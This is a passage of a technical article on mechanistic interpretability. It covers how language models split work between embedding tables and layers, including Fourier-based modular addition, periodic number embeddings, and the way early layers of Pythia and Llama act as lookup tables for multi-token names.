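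An earlier study suggests that the output side matters a lot. In *Not all parameters are born equal*, Bogoychev (2020) used one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so freezing the embedding also froze the unembedding. Freezing this matrix in a small language model raised perplexity from 37.4 to 118.4, while freezing attention raised it only to 47.5 and freezing the MLPs to 50.3. In Bochkov's larger models, where only the input side was fixed, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.5 to 18.6 with plain binary codes. The models differ in many other ways, but the frozen output matrix is probably a large part of why perplexity rose so much more in Bogoychev's.

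How much the embeddings contribute depends on the task too. In Bogoychev's largest translation model, which also shared the matrix, freezing it lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, only from 24.3 to 22.6. Training only that matrix gave 4.4. For language modelling, by contrast, training only the shared matrix gave a perplexity of 131.7, better than training only attention (209.3) or only the MLPs (157.3).

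### How to read a freezing result

Networks A and B from earlier show the main limit of these experiments. Training the embedding alongside a frozen MLP that does nothing could produce A. That would prove that an embedding can hold the table of answers, but not that B's embedding does, because B's table is in its MLP.

If a model can still learn a task with one part frozen, the task doesn't require learning in that part. Dong and colleagues replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions and trained the rest of the model. It classified restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative with 92.6% accuracy, slightly better than a normal transformer, but its accuracy on retrieval was 11.2%, compared with 100% for the normal transformer. The review task evidently doesn't need attention that responds to the text, though a normal transformer trained on the same reviews may still use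 it.

Large models can also compensate for frozen parts. In *Reservoir Transformers*, Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) froze four of the 24 encoder layers in a translation model at random values, and the model's best validation BLEU score rose slightly, from 24.69 to 25.11. This does not show that the corresponding layers of a normal model contain nothing.

If a model loses an ability when its embedding is frozen, the cause may be the training settings. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) compares two common schemes for setting starting values and learning rates. Freezing the embedding made training unstable and changed the best learning rate under one scheme, but under the other it had a modest effect that vanished in wide models. An experimenter who reuses the unfrozen model's settings may therefore blame the frozen embedding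 for a failure caused by a badly chosen learning rate.

A transformer described as "frozen" may still have parts that were trained, and these can affect the result. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) credits the frozen layers of GPT-2 with almost all the computation on new tasks, but the experimenters had trained new input and output layers and adjusted the normalisation inside the network. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested whether pretrained layers already represent who did what to whom in a sentence. With trainable embeddings, the layers in the two larger models appeared to contribute 12 to 19 points on a 100-point scale. This fell to 3 to 4 points once the experimenters froze every embedding row except that of one separator token, so most of the original effect had depended on the embeddings adapting to the task.

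Experimenters can check whether a frozen random part does anything useful by replacing it with one that does as little as possible. Bogoychev did this with matrices that mostly copy their input. Replacing random attention with these matrices lowered the translation score from 22.3 to 19.4, so the random attention had been contributing something. Replacing random MLPs lowered the score only from 23.2 to 22.9.

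Comparing random layers with pretrained ones tests whether the learned weights matter, but only if the random network is a fair baseline. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that six frozen layers from Google's Gemma 4 31B did clearly better than six random layers on copying and addition. On a third task, the random network never got past chance in 50,000 training steps, which shows that the transformer architecture alone was not enough in that set-up. But random networks get worse with depth, so a shallower one might have done better.

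None of these experiments shows where an ordinarily trained model stores information. To find out, experimenters have to alter the trained model itself, for example by overwriting embedding rows with new facts or transplanting number embeddings from another model. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a similar test for MLPs. A model memorises one set of sequences, then trains on another until it has forgotten the first. The experimenters then combine the MLP weights from before the switch with the attention weights from after it. If the MLP stored the first set, this hybrid should recall some of those sequences. Failure to recall them wouldn't rule out storage in the MLP, because the newer attention weights may no longer supply the inputs that the MLP's stored entries respond to.

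## How addition is divided between the embeddings, the layers and the unembedding

Researchers know more about how a normally trained network divides its work in modular addition than in any other task. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and has to give the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. On a clock face, for example, $p = 12$ and 10 plus 3 makes 1. The previous section showed that adding up table entries can't solve this task, so the layers have to combine the two numbers. But the embedding and unembedding can make that step very small.

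### Adding numbers as angles

If the numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi/p$, then adding two numbers means adding their angles. Sums of $p$ or more wrap around automatically.

The embedding row of each number gives its position on the circle, as the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. The layers need the position of the sum, which they can get by multiplying coordinates:

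$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The unembedding row of each candidate answer $c$ contains $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$. The candidate's score is the dot product of this row with the position of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate.

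Take $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, so that the right answer is 1. The embedding rows are (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5. The products give (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of 1. The scores are in the first row of this table:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 2\pi/7$ | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $w = 4\pi/7$ | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
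| $w = 6\pi/7$ | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer, 1, scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours 0 and 2. The other two rows repeat the calculation with $w$ doubled and tripled, which puts the same seven numbers around the circle in a different order. Different wrong answers come close at each frequency, so when the unembedding adds up the scores, the right answer leads by 3.5.

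The extra frequencies matter more for larger moduli. For $p = 113$, any single frequency puts the correct answer's score only about 0.0015 above the next highest, so the softmax would give them almost equal probabilities unless the network scaled the scores up by a very large factor.

### The same method in a trained network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer they had trained on 30% of all pairs for $p = 113$. The embedding matrix contained six frequencies of significant size, and later parts of the network used five of them. With equal weights, those five would make the right answer score about 2.4 higher than the next-best answer.

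The map from the MLP's neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along these directions, $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. Keeping only these directions halved the network's loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for guessing uniformly.

The network first memorised its training pairs and began to get unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement called grokking. To follow the change, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss initially fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was relying on memorised answers. From about pass 1,400 it rose while the ordinary training loss stayed flat. The network was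 therefore replacing its stored answers with the method above long before its accuracy on new pairs improved.

According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the circle in the last layer's weights usually becomes visible during training before the circle in the embedding settles.

### The step that remains for the layers

The layers have to compute four products for each frequency, then one sum and one difference. Attention can multiply because its weights depend on one token and scale the vector of another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. To see what happens when attention can't multiply, they fixed the attention weights of a small transformer so that it could only average the two embedding rows.

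The average is the midpoint between two points on the circle. Its first coordinate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(wa) + \cos(wb)\big) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big),$$

and the second is the same with a sine at the end. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, and the MLP has to double that angle.

It can do this approximately with absolute values, which ReLU units can supply because $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$. For a midpoint $(x, y)$, the vector

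$$\big(|x| - |y|,\; (|x+y| - |x-y|)/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

points in almost exactly the doubled direction. In the example, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is (−0.56, −0.27), and the new vector points at 52.7°. The answer 1 is at 51.4° and its neighbours are another 51.4° away on either side, so the error does no harm.

Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because the midpoints for each answer fall into a pair of opposite slices. Its weakness is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the centre, where all the slices meet. The scores therefore shrink with the distance between the inputs:

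$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

In the example, the right answer's lead falls from 0.38 to 0.23 with one frequency, and from 3.5 to 1.5 with three. When Zhong and colleagues cut the fixed-attention network's embedding down to a single circle, this formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. The network answered correctly 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

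Whether any trained network uses the clock is now in doubt. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the models that Zhong and colleagues released. For a given frequency, the inputs to the MLP's neurons formed the same disc of midpoints in the supposed clock network as in the pizza network, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that attention only adds the two rows in both networks, and that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

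This conflicts with the account of Nanda and colleagues, who found that two of their network's four attention heads approximately computed products. The dispute is about which layer combines the numbers and how. It doesn't affect the tables, because both algorithms start from the same circular embedding. An auditor therefore can't tell from these circles which operation the layers perform.

The computation between the tables can be very simple. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes a network in which each hidden unit adds two cosines, one from a table for $a$ and one from a table for $b$, each shifted by its own random phase, and applies a ReLU to the sum. For each candidate answer $c$, an output table multiplies the result by a third cosine, whose phase is the sum of the other two. Averaged over the random phases, each unit contributes a positive multiple of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$,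 so the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. Between the tables, the network only adds and applies the ReLU, which involves no trained parameters, and the modulus $p$ appears only in the tables.

Layers have to compute more if the input doesn't come from a table. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to add numbers that it received as pictures. The network had no embedding row for each number, so its layers had to produce the periodic features that an embedding matrix would have stored. It combined these features using the same trigonometric identities.

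### Periodic number embeddings in language models

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, but finding the last digit of $a+b$ is modular addition with $p = 10$, and finding whether the sum is odd is modular addition with $p = 2$.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues looked for matching periods in GPT-2 XL's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520. They treated each column of the embedding table as a sequence over the numbers and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly it repeats at each period. The strongest short periods were 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other pretrained models showed similar patterns, and *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that number embeddings are highly consistent across language models.

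After fine-tuning on sums of two numbers up to 260, GPT-2 XL got 99.74% of held-out problems right. Zhou and colleagues then filtered slow or fast periodic components out of what the layers added to the residual stream:

| Removed from | Slow components removed | Fast components removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the slow components of the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the fast components of attention, it was off by less than 6. The MLPs therefore mainly supply the approximate size of the sum, and attention mainly supplies its remainders. These tasks require different computation from the layers, because adding one table entry per number can produce an ordinary sum, as shown earlier, but not its last digit.

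### Transplanting the number embeddings

Zhou and colleagues also trained models on addition from random starting values. GPT-2 XL reached 94.44% accuracy, and its number embeddings had none of the short periods. Many of its answers were off by one, as expected from a model that estimates the size of the sum without working out its remainders. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, reached only 53.95%. When the researchers gave GPT-2 small the pretrained embedding matrix, froze it, and trained the other weights from random values, accuracy rose to 100%. The result was the same with five random seeds, and training was much faster.

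The transplant shows that what the model lacked was in the embedding table, because the layers weren't pretrained. It's weaker evidence that the periods were what mattered, since the pretrained rows also represent other things, such as the size of each number, and the experiment had no version with the periods filtered out. If the experiment also kept GPT-2's shared matrix, the transplant supplied the output table too, and it can't show whether the model improved because of the table's role at the input or at the output.

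In small networks, a trained embedding used only at the input is enough to avoid the long delay of grokking. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) trained a small network on modular addition, then used its embedding to initialize a larger network, which improved steadily on unseen pairs.

### When the last digit becomes readable

An embedding table can have a strong period of 10 even when a linear classifier can't reliably read a number's last digit from its row. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Convergent Evolution* with a table in which each row is a single number. Suppose the row for $n$ is its last digit plus 100 times the rest, so that 37 becomes $7 + 100 \times 3 = 307$. On average, the rows of numbers ending in 7 are 1 higher than those of numbers ending in 6, so the Fourier transform has a peak at period 10. But a linear classifier with ten classes can cut the line into at most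 ten intervals, and any long interval contains numbers with every last digit. For the numbers 0 to 999, the classifier can be right at most 10.9% of the time.

In real data too, a peak at period 10 doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in GloVe vectors, and even in a list of how often each number occurs in text. They trained several models on the same 10 billion tokens and measured how well a linear probe could read the last digit, on a scale from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. A transformer scored 85, while an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one step at a time, scored at chance despite having a stronger peak at period 10.

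Whether a probe can read the digit from the embeddings depends on how numbers occur in text. When Fu and colleagues kept the sequences of numbers natural but moved them into unrelated documents, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one, preserving only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance. The periodic peaks remained in both cases. An auditor who finds periodic structure in an embedding matrix should therefore check that a probe can read the remainder from held-out numbers before concluding that the model has learned anything useful.

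Training on arithmetic alone can also produce the structure, but only for some tokenizers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition, with one token for each number from 0 to 999. One group of transformers added numbers of up to nine digits, which take up to three tokens each. The other added numbers of up to three digits, with sums no higher than 999. The researchers then trained circular probes, which project each embedding row onto a circle and read the last digit from its angle. Chance accuracy is 10%, and the probes were right 84% of the time after nine-digit training and 11% after three-digit training.

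The explanation is that token values wrap around in nine-digit sums, where each output token is the sum of two input tokens, plus any carry, modulo 1,000. This makes it useful for the model to represent remainders modulo 1,000 and its divisors, including 2, 5 and 10. Three-digit sums never wrap around, so any method of adding works, and the embeddings varied with the random seed and the training algorithm. One three-digit model still learned to add pairs it had not seen, so addition doesn't require a readable last digit.

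The number base also affects which remainders are readable. Training on six-digit sums in base 15 made remainders by 3, 5 and 15 readable instead, while base 16 produced no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that 10 and 15 each have two different prime factors, which a model can treat separately, while 16 has only one.

These models used one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, and Fu and colleagues trace the pressure towards periodic structure to the output scores. The clock-like rows may therefore exist because they help to choose an answer token. The layers also receive these rows as input, and a probe can't show which of the two uses shaped them.

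### Llama adds months in base 10

Llama-3.1-8B represents months, weekdays and hours as circles, with 12 points for the months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 rather than by moving six places around the circle. It gets 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February.

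They located the variables by learning which few directions in the residual stream to swap between prompts so that the answer changes as predicted. At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18 (of 32), swapping the directions for the starting month nearly always changed the answer as predicted. Just after that MLP, the success rate had fallen by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the result of the addition instead. The circle of months was readable at the month's own token throughout, but at the last token it didn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25.

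The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Feucht and colleagues copied the result from the August prompt into an ordinary sum such as "a+b=". The model then tended to output 14, not 2 or a month. Across all the months prompts, it gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. This worked even for many questions that the model had originally got wrong. For "twenty months after October", it had reached 30 internally but failed to convert it to June. An auditor who saw only the wrong month might therefore blame the addition, although the error was in the conversion that followed.

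In layer 18, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP, perform most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on a circle with that period.

These neurons can also multiply, because Llama's MLPs are gated. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming vector's entries, passes one through a smooth variant of the ReLU, and multiplies the results. On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one sum that depended mainly on the starting point and another that depended mainly on the number to add, which closely resembles the products in the derivation. On ordinary addition problems, both weighted sums depended on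 both numbers.

Other evidence also places the addition in the middle layers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token, and MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the representation of their sum. Lookup tables may still handle the steps before and after the addition. A table could convert August to 8, since that requires only one token, and another might convert 14 to February, though Feucht and colleagues did not analyse that step.

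### Precomputation or input format

A periodic embedding can reasonably be called precomputation, because before the model runs, training has already worked out, for example, that 38 is even and ends in 8. The image generator had to do the equivalent work in its layers. GPT-2 small solved every problem when given the finished embedding table, but failed at almost half without it. The remaining step can also be generic enough to need no training, as in the networks with random layers.

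One argument for calling the embedding an input format is that no row contains the sum, because each row depends on only one of the two numbers being added. The rows in Nanda and colleagues' network don't list the possible sums in advance either. A row would need about 770 bits to list the answers for one number with all 113 partners, and the ten coordinates that the network uses hold at most 320 bits, even at 32 bits each.

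A format can also suit one operation and hinder another. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) argues that a network given sinusoidal codes has no shortcut for multiplication and must decode the numbers, multiply them and encode the result again. The rows help much more with sums than with products, which suggests that they don't store answers in general.

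An experiment with a fixed table gives some support to each view. In *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026) calculated the embeddings from a formula instead of learning them, with a separate block of sines and cosines for each of up to 16 primes. A number's remainder by 7 can be read directly from the block for 7, so this part of the work was done in advance, but a small trained network still had to find the relevant block and combine the two numbers. Removing the block for the prime in question lowered accuracy by 54 to 93 percentage points, while removing any other block usually had little effect. The arrangement of the table determined where in the network the useful information went. When they scattered the same sines and cosines across the blocks at random, removing the corresponding block lowered accuracy by only 10 to 55 points, and removing the others lowered it by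 14 to 46.

Whether a periodic embedding row is better described as a precomputed answer or as an input format depends on the question, as in the earlier odd-or-even example. The row is a precomputed answer to a question about one number, such as its last digit, but for a sum it is only an input format. An auditor who reads the last digit from a number's embedding has therefore not shown that the table stores sums.

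The embedding table can contribute to wrong sums even if it is only a format for numbers. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe for sinusoidal patterns that reads numbers from the input embeddings of several open models almost perfectly. The precision of the embeddings explained a large share of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and adjusting the embeddings to fit the pattern more closely reduced those errors. Errors can also come from how the layers use the digits. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, changed one digit of a number inside Llama 3 8B by reversing its position on the digit's circle at layer 3. The model then output exactly the intended number only 10–15% of the time and came close about half the time,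 so it probably represents numbers in other ways too.

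## Recognising early layers that act as a larger embedding table

Most names and many words span several tokens, so no single embedding row can represent them, and the first few layers have to combine the tokens. For many names, this resembles looking up an entry in a second, much larger embedding table. An auditor who finds a fact in the residual stream at layer 6 may therefore be seeing a retrieved entry rather than the first step of a chain of reasoning.

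### Why the pieces are not enough

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which one model's tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian". An earlier study of that model found neurons that responded to the two tokens in combination. Researchers call this assembly of words from tokens "detokenization".

Adding up one entry per token can't separate real players from invented ones, just as it can't compute exclusive-or. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, and any such sum that puts both above a threshold must also put at least one of the invented players Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan above it. To recall the sport of the real players without assigning it to the invented ones, the model needs entries keyed by both tokens together. There are far too many possible pairs to store them all, so training can only create entries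 for combinations that matter in the training text.

Attention and MLPs can together provide such a table. Attention copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where an MLP neuron can compute the AND of the two. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching on Llama2-7B and traced this process to layer 1 for English words. Attention sends the last piece of a word a signal that identifies the earlier pieces, passing it from piece to piece if necessary, and the MLP combines this signal with the last piece's embedding.

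The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families. They took one to five layers in models that encode position by rotating the query and key vectors, and five to ten in models with learned position vectors, like GPT-2. An auditor therefore can't assume that the table ends at the same layer in every model.

### The first MLP as a second embedding matrix

In some models, the first MLP is exactly equivalent to a lookup table with one entry per token. Pythia's attention and MLP run in parallel in each layer, so the first MLP receives only the token's embedding row, as do the MLPs in *MemoryLLM*. In GPT-2, attention runs before the MLP, so the equivalence is only approximate. *L³* (2026) describes a design that builds token-keyed tables into later layers.

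The first MLP's table seems to add more than a linear recoding of the embedding. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP at a time with the linear map that best imitated it. In Pythia 2.8B, perplexity rose by 513% for layer 0 but only 1.9% for layer 10. Part of the rise at layer 0 may come from fitting the map on only 10,000 tokens of text, which missed most of the vocabulary. The result also depends on the model. In GPT-2 Large, replacing a single MLP never raised perplexity by more than 3.7%.

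In *Successor Heads*, a study of attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4", Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) treated the first MLP's output as a token's effective embedding. In Pythia 1.4B, these outputs tended to share a component for numbers with the same last digit, and the successor head used that component. A linear probe trained to read the last digit from number tokens also gave the right position for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as 2 for "February". Table entries can therefore have a lot of structure, even when looking them up takes no context-dependent computation.

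### How Pythia recalls an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding*, a series of Google DeepMind posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), is the most detailed attempt to explain how a table for whole names works. The researchers wanted to know, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by one worked example about golf, for 1,500 players of baseball, basketball and American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, which they point out could still include some lucky guesses.

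The Google DeepMind team first reduced the model to the parts that mattered. Layers 0 and 1 combine the tokens of the name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the result into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Later attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

The team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier derived from the weights of the layer 16 head and the unembedding, which lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. The same classifier was about 90% accurate when applied after layer 6. Deleting the text before the name made little difference, so the model looks up the sport even without an earlier cue to do so. Replacing attention from layer 2 onwards with its average also did little harm. With both changes, accuracy was 85% after layer 6 and reached 94% when the team included more MLP layers.

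For names of exactly two tokens, the team replaced layers 0 and 1 with two actual lookup tables, one for first names and one for surnames, and added the two entries. The reduced model, a sum of two vectors followed by five MLPs with about 50,000 neurons, still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. A sum of two entries cannot respond only to the right pairs of names, so the five MLPs had to combine the first name and surname.

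### Two explanations of the five MLPs

The simplest explanation is that many neurons each recognise names in a single step. One neuron might fire for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan by detecting either first name together with either surname. It would also fire for Tim Jordan, but other neurons would cover different sets of athletes, so these errors would average out while the correct facts add up.

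The Google DeepMind team tested three predictions of this explanation, and all three failed. One prediction was that the five MLPs wouldn't need one another's output, because every neuron would work directly from the tokens. But performance dropped significantly when the team replaced the output one MLP passes to another with its average, especially for the output of layer 2. This test alone isn't decisive, because layer 2 might only rescale the token vectors in a fixed way that later layers rely on.

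If the neurons recognise the name, the same ones should matter for every fact about a person. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and removed the neurons one at a time. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year he entered the NBA draft and a year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

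The third test measured where the model combines the names. For any quantity in the network, such as a neuron's activity, the team calculated

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other surname}) - E(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + E(\text{neither}),$$

where $E$ is an average over names. If the averages are 5, 2, 2 and 1, the result is 2, so the full name produces more activity than its parts explain. For a sum of separate contributions, the result is zero. The team measured how much of this excess arose inside the neurons that feed the layer 16 head directly, by comparing their activity before and after the activation function. The median share was about 23%, when single-step recognition predicts nearly all of it. Earlier neurons must have done much of the combining. The team warns that the calculation involved many subjective choices, though the result held up when they varied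 them.

In the other explanation, the first few MLPs act like a hash function, scrambling the sum of a name's tokens into a vector almost perpendicular to those of all other names. Later MLPs then look up that vector. Scrambling would separate Michael Jordan from Michael Duncan, so one neuron could respond to all basketball players without also responding to mixtures of their names.

Pure scrambling would treat every name alike and preserve no information about the sport. A linear probe tested on held-out names should then be right a third of the time until the lookup begins. The probe was already right about half the time on the summed tokens, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. Both groups used the same first names and surnames, so the difference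 must come from the combinations.

The team found better evidence that the layers separate names from mixtures of their parts. They compared the average MLP output for two known names with the average after swapping the surnames. For a linear layer, the two averages are identical. The team scored the distance between the averages on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no closer than for unrelated names). Most of the MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 with randomly shuffled weights. Training had therefore made the MLPs better at separating the names from the mixtures, but any nonlinear layer does this to some extent, so the result doesn't show that scrambling is their main purpose.

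One neuron in layer 5 looked like part of a lookup stage. It distinguished baseball players from the others with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing its output with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Among other things, the neuron amplified a baseball signal that was already there. On other text, it also responded to seemingly unrelated words, such as "External" in "External Links".

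The team rejected both single-step recognition and pure scrambling. Their results fit a mixed version, in which early layers scramble names but also begin to store the sport. They found this version extremely hard to test, because almost any pattern would fit some mixture of the two.

### Whether such a table has an inside to interpret

The Google DeepMind team came to think that the intermediate properties they had been looking for might not exist. In a pure memorisation task, the examples already seen don't help with new ones. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for is very little help in predicting which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. If some general property of names predicted the answer, the task would allow generalisation and wouldn't be pure memorisation. A network that solves such a task therefore has no useful general property to compute on the way to the answer.

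A network that purely memorises can still have intermediate values, but they only describe particular examples. A neuron might have an activity of 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. Each neuron is then a lookup table over the names, and the network adds up thousands of these tables so that the right answer comes out highest. Any network with a finite set of inputs can be described this way, but in an image classifier, a neuron's list of activities may also have a shorter description, such as "there is a vertical edge on the left". In pure memorisation, the team argues, the list is the only description, and the full explanation of the network is the table of names and answers.

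The argument is convincing for pure memorisation, but recalling athletes' sports isn't purely that. The probe's 50% on the summed tokens shows that parts of a name give some clue to the sport. The team calls this memorisation with rules of thumb and compares it to forming English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "child" needs a separate entry. A search for general properties could still succeed for the part that follows rules. The team's failure to find such properties is also limited evidence, since they studied 1,500 facts in a subnetwork of about 50,000 neurons, and many explanations remain possible.

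A table could also have an intelligible design even if none of its intermediate values means anything. The team suggests one such possibility, that the neurons might act like a large ensemble of weak predictors. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) describes a way to construct MLPs that store facts, with a proof that they work. For some embeddings, the number of bits needed grows with the number of facts at the theoretically optimal rate, and transformers can learn to use the finished MLPs for recall. An engineer could explain every weight in such an MLP by the rule that produced it. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same design, but it does mean that it may be possible to explain how a table works beyond calling it a lookup table.

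What the table contains usually matters more to an auditor than how it is built. The practical difficulty is recognising that a group of layers is acting as a table.

### Telling a table from a procedure

Suppose that some early layers respond to a pair of tokens. They might hold a table of athletes' sports, or they might carry out a procedure such as adding two numbers. In an ideal case, the available tests would give these results:

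| Test | Table of athletes' sports | Procedure for adding |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the output with its average for the last token | answers lost | answers lost |
| Replace it with its average for the pair | no effect | no effect |
| Cut the context to the pair | no effect | no effect |
| Try pairs that were not in training | right only by luck | right |
| Look for intermediate values shared by many pairs | none except the answer | for example, the sum's last digit |

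Averaging and cutting the context show which tokens the output depends on, so they give the same results for a table and a procedure. Only tests on unseen pairs and checks for shared intermediate values can tell the two apart.

To run the averaging test, an experimenter averages a component's output over a large sample of text, separately for each token or run of tokens, and then runs the model with the averages in place of the real outputs. Suppose an MLP raises the score for "basketball" by 1 at "Jordan" after "Michael", lowers it by 1 after "Neil", and the two names are equally common. The effects cancel in the average for "Jordan", so using that average removes them. Using a separate average for each full name preserves them exactly, so the key has to include the first name.

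If nothing changes, a table could replace the component on that text. The test shows nothing for a run of tokens that occurs only once in the sample, because the average is then just the original output. The averages should therefore come from different text than the test. Even then, overall loss depends mostly on common tokens, so a component could pass the test even if the table fails on every rare name.

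In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) applied the same idea to attention. They measured the average attention from each type of token to each other type, then replaced the attention that the model computes from the context with these averages. Early in training, the substitution left the loss on real text unchanged in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Around the time the models began to copy patterns from earlier in the prompt, the losses with and without the substitution began to differ, and the difference grew from there. Attention early in training can therefore be little more than a table indexed by token type, but this isn't true of the finished model.

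They also used averaged attention and the model's own MLPs to predict each common token's average vector at every layer. In GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between the predicted and measured vectors was above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 at the last layer. Running each token through the model alone gave a worse prediction at every layer, so averaging over real text is a better way to estimate a token's typical output. Any single occurrence of the token may still lie far from the average, even when the average is predicted well.

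Averages for single tokens can also fail to carry over to new text. For each occurrence of a token, Balogh measured how much the loss rose when a linear map replaced the MLP in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium. On one sample of Wikipedia, 221 tokens seemed to need the real MLP. Of the 149 that appeared often enough in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still did, and for 40 the linear map now gave a lower loss. The correlation between the two samples was 0.04. If that MLP were a table of single tokens, the same tokens should have needed it in both samples, though a table with longer keys could still produce this result.

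Cutting the context is a simpler test. The Google DeepMind team took ordinary text, deleted everything except the last few tokens, and compared the residual stream at the final token before and after the cut. They first subtracted the average vector, because the vectors share a large common part that makes any two look similar. With five tokens left, the similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones, falling gradually from layer 0 to about layer 10. Even just after layer 0, the similarity was far higher with five tokens than with only the current one.

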